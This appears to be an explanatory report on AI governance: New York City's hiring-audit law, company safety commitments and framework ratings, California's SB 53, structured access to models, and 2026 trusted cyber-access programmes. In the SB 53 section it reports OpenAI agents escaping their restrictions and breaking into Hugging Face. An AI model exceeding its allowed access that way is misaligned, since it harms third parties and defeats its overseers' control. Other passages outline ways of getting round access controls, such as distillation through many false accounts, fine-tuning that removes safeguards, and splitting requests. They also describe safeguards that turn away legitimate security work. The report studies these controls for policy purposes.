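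Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too little data from actual use, and Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had used scores from a random number generator. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. So even when an audit exists, it may not measure what the law's drafters wanted.

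Evidence that employers repeated the audit every year, as required, was also patchy. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the deadline, or may have stopped using the tool.

### Enforcement by the city

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but few could reach it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

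DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about methods and about auditors' independence. These were not proven violations, and several may have concerned the same company. But DCWP had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so its review covered only companies that had made a visible effort and missed those that had published nothing.

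DCWP replied, correctly, that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the agency has hardly looked. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Such a process matters because job seekers rarely know how much weight an employer gave to its software, so most have no basis for a complaint.

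Lack of money and expertise explains some of this. In testimony on another city bill, DCWP said it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the job. The state government has similar trouble with its own use of AI. The Comptroller found in 2025 that New York State had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies, according to City & State (2026).

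The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers that had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One of the companies that replied to Wright and colleagues had also decided not to use its tools for jobs in the city. These decisions are not evidence of fairer hiring, because human recruiters discriminate too, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

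### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting on capabilities and risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76% of the time, then settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

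The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models.

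The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average about 17%.) Weight security is very important for restricted access because someone who steals the weights can use the model without being vetted. A zero could reflect poor security or sensible secrecy about good security. It could also reflect a commitment that made little sense for the company, since some signatories build few models of their own.

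High scores also need careful interpretation. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks for that reason. The other eight averaged 84%. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues knew about this conflict and gave credit for any constructive step.

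The scores also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare them with, and their search covered actions from the start of 2023, months before the first companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

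### Ratings of frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks contain more specific promises, and companies can now face penalties for breaking some of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm, detailed promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

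Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best available passage on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the median and this combined best score for each part of the frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median | Combined best | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk |
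| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% | Limits on acceptable risk used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Plans against loss of control were mostly topics for research |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit |

Stelling and colleagues considered risk analysis the weakest area, since even the best passages add up to a score of only 39%. Governance is the easiest to improve because companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company can copy them without waiting for advances in safety research.

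We should be careful with the exact scores. Aviation and nuclear power are demanding comparisons, and the ranking depends on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also assesses companies' other safety work, put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped write the framework of G42, the AI company that came third. The scores are also becoming dated because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

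More importantly, these ratings assess documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score better than a cautious one with a short framework. xAI had committed in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version, published after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds.

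### The first results under SB 53 and the EU rules

California's SB 53, which makes such promises enforceable, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues kept rating the company's older voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. This is only one example, but it fits the worry that companies will put less into a document when they can be fined for breaking it.

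The first big test of California's SB 53 was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

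A high reporting threshold may keep officials from missing a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But an AI system that breaks into another company's computers is a clear warning sign, even if nobody gets hurt. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and a threshold that excludes this incident will exclude many others.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports California has received. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* notes that the reports are exempt from public records requests and that companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The state will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can bring a case, so an employee or rival who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

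Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should implement SB 53, saw the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They argued that governments that act early on AI may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On their account, it would be unfair to judge SB 53 by whether it made AI safer in its first year. But the evidence should at least be reaching the government, and the Hugging Face case suggests that some of the most useful evidence is not. They too called for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to check companies' claims. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.

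By December 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. Early results are also hard to see because the Commission prefers dialogue to formal action. Model Reports are largely confidential, so outsiders may not know whether their contents concern the AI Office.

The framework ratings give a rough idea of how much companies had to improve. The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, but many of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues read relied on subjective terms. Companies that signed the Code should have had to rewrite those passages. A new round of ratings could show whether they did, at least in their published frameworks.

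### Ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers, and few of the rules above apply to them. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied public information from nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. Fowler (2026), in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, reported that 44% had published an AI strategy, but 76% of those showed no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of AI training data. Only about one company in ten had both a published strategy and a visible policy on data quality.

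Other safeguards were also scarce. For example, 14% of companies had a public policy to limit AI's negative effects on workers, 7% reported an assessment of its effects on human rights, and 2% mentioned a way for people to complain.

Fowler also wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The data can't establish that, because researchers looked for a document and did not find one, as with the missing notices in New York, and a company may keep its assessment private. Some of the companies may also use so little AI that they have little to assess. The low figures still show that customers, workers and investors can check very little.

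### Whether harm has fallen

None of these studies tested whether a measure reduced harm. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

Researchers could in principle study the law's effect on harm in hiring, but they would need to know how often employers selected people from each group before and after July 2023, both in New York and in a similar city without such a law. The published audits can't supply this data because they begin only when the law does, come from employers that chose to publish, and leave out many applicants. Even comparing one year's audits with the next is difficult, because some 2024 reports reused data from 2023.

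The effect of a law meant to prevent catastrophes is much harder to measure. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a good law would halve this to 1%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 82% without the law and 90% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked, and a first year without one would be almost no evidence.

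Researchers have to look at smaller events instead, such as break-ins, near misses and tests in which experts try to defeat a safeguard. These can also be hard to interpret. If California's reports show more incidents in 2028 than in 2027, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become better at noticing and reporting them.

### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of these measures can reply that new rules usually start badly. The Cornell students did their search when the law was four months old and businesses that audit hiring software were only starting up. Stelling and colleagues accepted that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster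 than detailed rules can.

This is a good reason not to abandon the measures now. Companies need time to learn what a law requires, and agencies need time to hire and train people. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which is the kind of correction one would hope for in a law's third year.

But some of the problems will not go away with time. Unless New York City changes Local Law 144, an employer in 2030 will have the same freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover its software, and the same reason to hide a bad audit. Air pollution regulation is much older, and Wright and colleagues cite research showing that companies and their outside auditors in that field had reported false data. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear explanation, which we would not expect if the frameworks scored low only because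 they were new.

Better records would help settle the question. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep old versions. That would make it much easier to see whether audits improve. It would not solve null compliance, because employers that consider themselves exempt would still send nothing. To address that, the city would also have to ask every employer above a certain size whether it uses software to screen candidates and how much weight it gives the result.

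## What is structured access, and how does it work?

Structured access works through the software itself, whereas most of the measures described so far work through documents, such as audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. The vetted access in the EU's Code of Practice is one form of structured access.

Toby Shevlane (2022) named the idea in *Structured Access* and set out two aims for the controls. They should prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or building another like it. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that print DNA to order. The customer gets the DNA but not the printing equipment, and the laboratory screens each order for attempts to make a bioweapon.

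### Lending the tool and keeping the information

A model's weights are stored in a file that people can copy, and on a suitable computer that file is also a tool that can write an essay or look for flaws in software. A developer can therefore share a model by handing over the file, or it can keep the file, run the model itself and let other people send requests. Shevlane compared the second way to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

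Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose, and how much of its ability they get. The developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data (a software control) or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients (a procedural control). Removing the text would also make the model worse for a medical translator. Vetting avoids that but relies on applicants telling the truth about their plans.

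Users can undo both controls if they have the file and the training code. A user could train the model further on medical text and restore the missing ability. Someone with enough computing power could repeat the original training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting fails too, because an approved user can send the file to someone the developer rejected.

Use controls therefore need modification and reproduction controls to protect them. The developer can withhold the weights and training code, defend its servers against theft, and make distillation harder. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, so it works even if the weights never leave the server.

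A limit on the number of requests helps only if the developer also knows who its users are. For example, if someone copying the model needs five million answers and each account may send 2,000 requests a day, collecting them through one account would take almost seven years. With 500 accounts under false names, it would take five days.

### Why withholding part of the information rarely works

A developer could instead publish some information about a model and keep the most dangerous parts secret. This approach resembles structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for systems that enforce rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A sniffer dog is a simple example, since its handler learns whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about the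 contents.

Trask and colleagues divided the problem into five parts, which they illustrated with a letter:

- input privacy: the envelope hides the contents from the postal service
- output privacy: the writer leaves sensitive details out of the letter
- input verification: the signature shows who wrote it
- output verification: the wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it
- flow governance: the letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open

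They also described three obstacles. People who receive information can usually copy it and do what they like with it. Information often comes in bundles, as when a driver's licence proves someone's age but also reveals everything else on the card. A trusted third party can help with both problems, but somebody then has to oversee the third party.

According to Shevlane, structured transparency governs what people know about a system, while structured access also governs what they can do with it. The two overlap more than this suggests, because the definition of structured transparency from Trask and colleagues already covers what people do with their knowledge. But the distinction matters in practice, because a model can be very useful to someone who knows nothing about its weights. The developer can therefore avoid the copying problem by never handing over the weights.

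Partial disclosure works well for facts. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep their locations secret. A weapon's blueprint or a working program is "how-to" information, which has many uses, some good and some harmful. Shevlane argued that such information has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses and too little for the harmful ones, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for any purpose.

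His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) released the model in *DialoGPT* but withheld the code that generates its replies, because the replies were occasionally toxic. That code was easy to replace. Microsoft's project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), links to several substitutes by other programmers, including a ten-line script. Users could therefore get either no replies or all of them, including the toxic ones.

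Shevlane acknowledged that people who bother to look for the missing code may be more responsible on average, but he considered leaving it out a very imprecise way to control use. Microsoft may not have meant the missing code as a strong barrier, since one of its main reasons for releasing the model was to help researchers study offensive output. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration of a chatbot with toxicity controls, which was closer to structured access. But anyone who wanted toxic replies could download the model without an invitation.

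Disclosure has two further problems. A developer that publishes a file cannot take it back, even if the file turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (Shevlane) links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible. Recipients can also pass information on. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a version on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

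### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

A recent case shows the uses and limits of partial disclosure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

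They did tell the public that the weaknesses exist and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and they urged everyone to move to those standards faster. This partial disclosure helps defenders without telling attackers how to break anything. The methods are harder to disclose in part, because an explanation detailed enough for a bank's engineers to test their own systems would probably also help someone attack the bank.

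Other researchers now know from the warning alone that there is something to find. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

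The companies have more options with the models than with the findings. They said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A hosted model can still explain encryption to a student while refusing to help with such an attack, and the developer can allow approved specialists to do more. OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for hacking when it announced a broad release of its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, at first, only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber capabilities.

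### On the user's machine or in the cloud

Structured access does not strictly require a cloud service. A developer can put a restricted model on a phone or in a car and try to stop the owner from tampering with it, though Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle".

| Control | Model on the user's machine | Model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | Licence keys or selective sharing, but recipients may pass copies on | Every user logs in, and the developer can refuse an account |
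| Limiting purposes | Mostly through the design of the model | Also through rules that the developer checks against actual use |
| Filtering requests and answers | A skilled user may remove the filter | The filter runs on the developer's servers |
| Monitoring | The developer cannot see what the user does | The developer can record requests and answers |
| Limiting volume | The user's hardware sets the limit | The developer sets a quota |
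| Withdrawing access | Possible if a licence key expires and the user cannot bypass it | The developer closes the account or removes the capability |
| Preventing modification | Technical locks on the weights | The user has no copy to modify |
| Preventing reproduction | The developer can disguise the model's structure, but the user has the file | Server security, and quotas against distillation |

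Researchers have proposed several technical locks for local models. One method replaces the model with a smaller, simpler one that hides the original's structure and is harder to train further. Another adds weights that have no effect until someone changes them, and then the model stops working properly. A third makes the model perform well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. Shevlane saw a need for more work on such locks because a self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on a constant internet connection.

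Hosting models in the cloud has its own weaknesses. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Beyond Release* that this can override a model's safeguards even when its weights stay secret and the customer means no harm. The developer therefore has to check proposed changes as well as ordinary requests. Thieves can also steal the keys that customers' software uses to identify itself.

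Structured access also has drawbacks for honest users. A hospital may not want to send patient records to another company's servers, and a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment may find that the developer has changed the model without notice. Giving users a local copy solves both problems, but the developer then loses most of its control over the model.

Running a secure service is also expensive for a university laboratory or a small company. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

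### One request, step by step

An engineer at a water company might ask a hosted model to find flaws in the software that controls the company's pumps. Services differ in the details, but a careful one could handle the request in seven steps.

The service first checks the engineer's account, including whether the developer has approved it for security work. It then compares the request with the purpose the water company gave when it applied. If the company had approval only for a customer service chatbot, the engineer's request should fail at this point. When OpenAI (2020) launched its first API, it reviewed each proposed application before it went live. The reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the applicant would do about misuse.

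Next, a filter screens the text of the request. An attacker who had stolen the same pump software could type the same words, so the filter can't distinguish the engineer from the attacker by the text alone. The account and the approved purpose provide the missing information, unless the attacker has also stolen the engineer's password.

The request then reaches the model, which may have learned in training to refuse some tasks. The developer or the customer can narrow its behaviour further with instructions and examples. Shevlane described a mathematics chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Its hidden instructions contained several sample questions, including one about a presidential candidate that the chatbot declined to answer. The programmer hoped the model would follow the pattern and decline other questions unrelated to mathematics.

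A second filter screens the answer. It might let through a description of the flaw and a suggested repair but block a finished program for breaking in. The service also logs the exchange so the developer can look for patterns they couldn't see in a single request. One question about pumps is normal for this engineer, but questions about the pumps of 40 other companies would deserve a closer look.

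The last step is revocation. The developer can close the engineer's account if the engineer breaks the rules, or withdraw the capability from everyone if it turns out to be too dangerous, but the developer cannot take back answers it has already sent.

Adding more filters helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss one in ten harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, only one in 100 would get past both, but wording that fools the first may well produce an answer that fools the second, so more than that may get through. Filters also block legitimate requests. If each wrongly stops 1% of them, about 20,000 out of every million will fail.

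### From GPT-2 to the spread of open-weight models

OpenAI took a much simpler approach with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so at first it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

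In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the delay in releasing GPT-2 gave OpenAI time to study the risks and gave other people time to adapt. They found minimal evidence of misuse, although they could not rule out secret use by governments or sophisticated criminals. Students elsewhere had reproduced GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model. The OpenAI team concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results.

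Shevlane does not count this staged release as structured access, for two reasons. Holding back the larger models was a crude control, because the smaller ones were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. People who downloaded a version could also modify it as they wished. He classes the release as selective disclosure, like DialoGPT. That seems right for the public release, but some of OpenAI's research partners used the larger models through a secure interface, which is closer to his definition of structured access.

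OpenAI made a different choice in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API, at first to a limited group of customers. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model. The API would bring in money, smaller businesses could use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. Commercial and safety motives both favored the API, so we can learn little from this decision about what a company will do when they conflict.

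The flexibility proved useful. In a review of its first two years with the API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. If a developer had built its restrictions into a downloadable model, it could not have changed them for people who already had copies.

In the years after GPT-2, large companies mostly kept their strongest language models closed or restricted. Open-weight models have since become much more capable. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different comparison and put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. A developer can still closely control its own model, but the people it turns away have increasingly good alternatives.

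### The range from closed to open

Developers have more options than keeping a model secret or giving it away. Solaiman arranged them in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | More of the system over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted access | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
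| API access | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | BLOOM |

Structured access fits best in the middle, with hosted and API access. But an API is not enough by itself, because a developer that sells access to anyone with a credit card and never checks what they do with it protects its weights but has hardly any controls on how the model is used.

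Staged release doesn't fit the scale well because it describes timing, and a developer can stage access to a hosted model as easily as to a downloadable one. Solaiman also treated gating (admitting only selected people) as a separate choice that developers can combine with several levels.

Most models that people call "open" today belong on the fifth level. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable releases included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This omission matters a lot to researchers who want to know how a model came to behave as it does, but much less to someone who wants to misuse the model, who needs only the weights.

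The 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Release*, added that people may still be unable to use a released model. Solaiman and colleagues asked whether people can afford to run it, have the skills and software to use it, and can get what they need from it, for example in their own language. They estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, not including servers. Many people could more easily use a closed model through a free web page.

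The high cost of running open-weight models keeps some people from misusing them, but it is a poor substitute for vetting because it stops a student with a good research idea and does little to stop a well-funded criminal group. Cost is also less of a barrier with smaller models distilled from large ones, which can run on a personal computer.

### A rule that applies at the moment of use

Shevlane presented structured access as part of a move "beyond high-level principles" towards measures that developers implement. A principle such as prevention of harm gives a developer an aim. A law against hacking mostly takes effect after a break-in, if the police can find the culprit. A hosted service, by contrast, can apply a rule to each request before the user receives an answer, even with millions of users.

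Structured access can also supply several of the steps that a working measure needs. The access policy can state which uses are forbidden, each request triggers a check, the logs provide evidence, and a user who breaks the rules can lose access within minutes. Independent checking is the weak step, because the developer usually writes the rules and keeps the logs, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it enforces them. A law can help by requiring the developer to show the evidence to a regulator.

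Restrictions on users cannot make an unsafe model safe, so vetting customers does not replace careful design of the model, which Shevlane included among his software controls. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face was inadvertent, so better checks on customers' intentions would not have corrected the behaviour of OpenAI's models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still shut it down, but only after noticing the problem, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

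A service also cannot control what people do with its answers. A patient criminal could split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and send them from different accounts, or use a hosted model for the harmless parts and an open-weight model for the rest.

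## How do AI companies run restricted access today?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. These programmes concern cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often want the same help. OpenAI began by checking the identities of large numbers of defenders, while Anthropic began by choosing about 50 institutions, but by December the two programmes had become much more alike.

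### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals in security work, and a few organisations got more permissive models, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the check uses a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

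OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. Anyone could use the default GPT-5.5, which had standard safeguards. For example, it would help a company review its own code but might decline to write a program that exploits a known flaw.

At the middle level, verified defenders used the same model with less sensitive classifiers (automatic filters). A defender could get that program to check that a repair worked. The model would also help analyse malware or take apart software without its source code. OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords and other credentials, avoid detection, keep unauthorised access to a system, deploy malware or exploit somebody else's systems.

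The top level gave access to a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It would carry out authorised attacks on live systems, as penetration testers do when a company hires them to look for ways in. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

Members also had to protect their accounts from theft. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most capable and permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests, because without those records it would have little chance of noticing misuse.

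### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic's new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. On 7 April it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. One of the 11 was Google, which competes with Anthropic in frontier models.

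The partners were to use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which were largely missing from the first group.

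Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list the requirements or name the newcomers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two of the newcomers, Netskope and Rubrik, from its own sources. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying for a place.

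### Why the designs differed

OpenAI preferred objective criteria for access, such as proof of identity, that it could increasingly check automatically. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin of OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

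Anthropic's main argument was that the organisations that maintain the most widely used software needed time to repair its flaws before other companies had models like Mythos. In June it expected many companies to have such models within six to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic agreed that access would have to grow, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

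The disagreement is partly due to differences between the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was a more permissive version of a publicly available model, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a more capable model that the public could not use. An impostor in OpenAI's programme would get fewer refusals, while one in Anthropic's would get abilities that hardly anyone else had.

If one approved applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, a programme with 5,000 verified individuals would have about five impostors, while a programme with 200 organisations would probably have none. This comparison slightly understates the smaller programme's risk, because each organisation may give access to dozens of employees, one of whom could be dishonest or careless. The smaller programme also leaves far more honest defenders without access.

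OpenAI's practice was less open than its principle suggests. It offered its first permissive cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It too was choosing who got the most sensitive tools, although it set the threshold for restriction higher and promised to change it. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI described the policy more accurately, saying that defenders should get broad access, but that how much they get should depend on trust, validation and safeguards.

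### A public version of the restricted model

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for safeguards that block too much. It had said that the hard part was making them both strong and precise. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work. The safeguards divert some requests to a weaker model, which may include questions about breaking into a server. A biologist who wants help with a spreadsheet still gets the full model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, for approved users.

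Anthropic later used a similar mechanism in its Opus models. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a coding session in September in which the safeguards on Opus 5.5 stopped an answer and the older Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger the switch without typing anything suspicious. According to the accompanying warning, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

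Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so security professionals run into these blocks often. Anthropic chose this to limit what criminals could do with the models. The more cyber work the models block, the more Anthropic needs a reliable way to give legitimate users access.

The US government later issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but by August the company was widening access to Mythos 5 again. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that more defenders would get the model's cyber capabilities, partly through security companies' products. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for people who repair open-source software.

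### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began as a much smaller scheme than Glasswing. It was free, had a single level, and lifted some cyber restrictions on Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals, but it did not include Mythos. Van de Meer applied after the interruption in September, passed an identity check and got access.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded the programme to three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier and do not need new approval for current models. The table shows the rules set out in Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

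| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
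| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government |

To get Specialized Access, the highest tier, an applicant must show that it has authority to test critical infrastructure systems and name the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power station does not by itself qualify a company. Most operators of critical infrastructure need help defending their systems, which the lowest tier covers.

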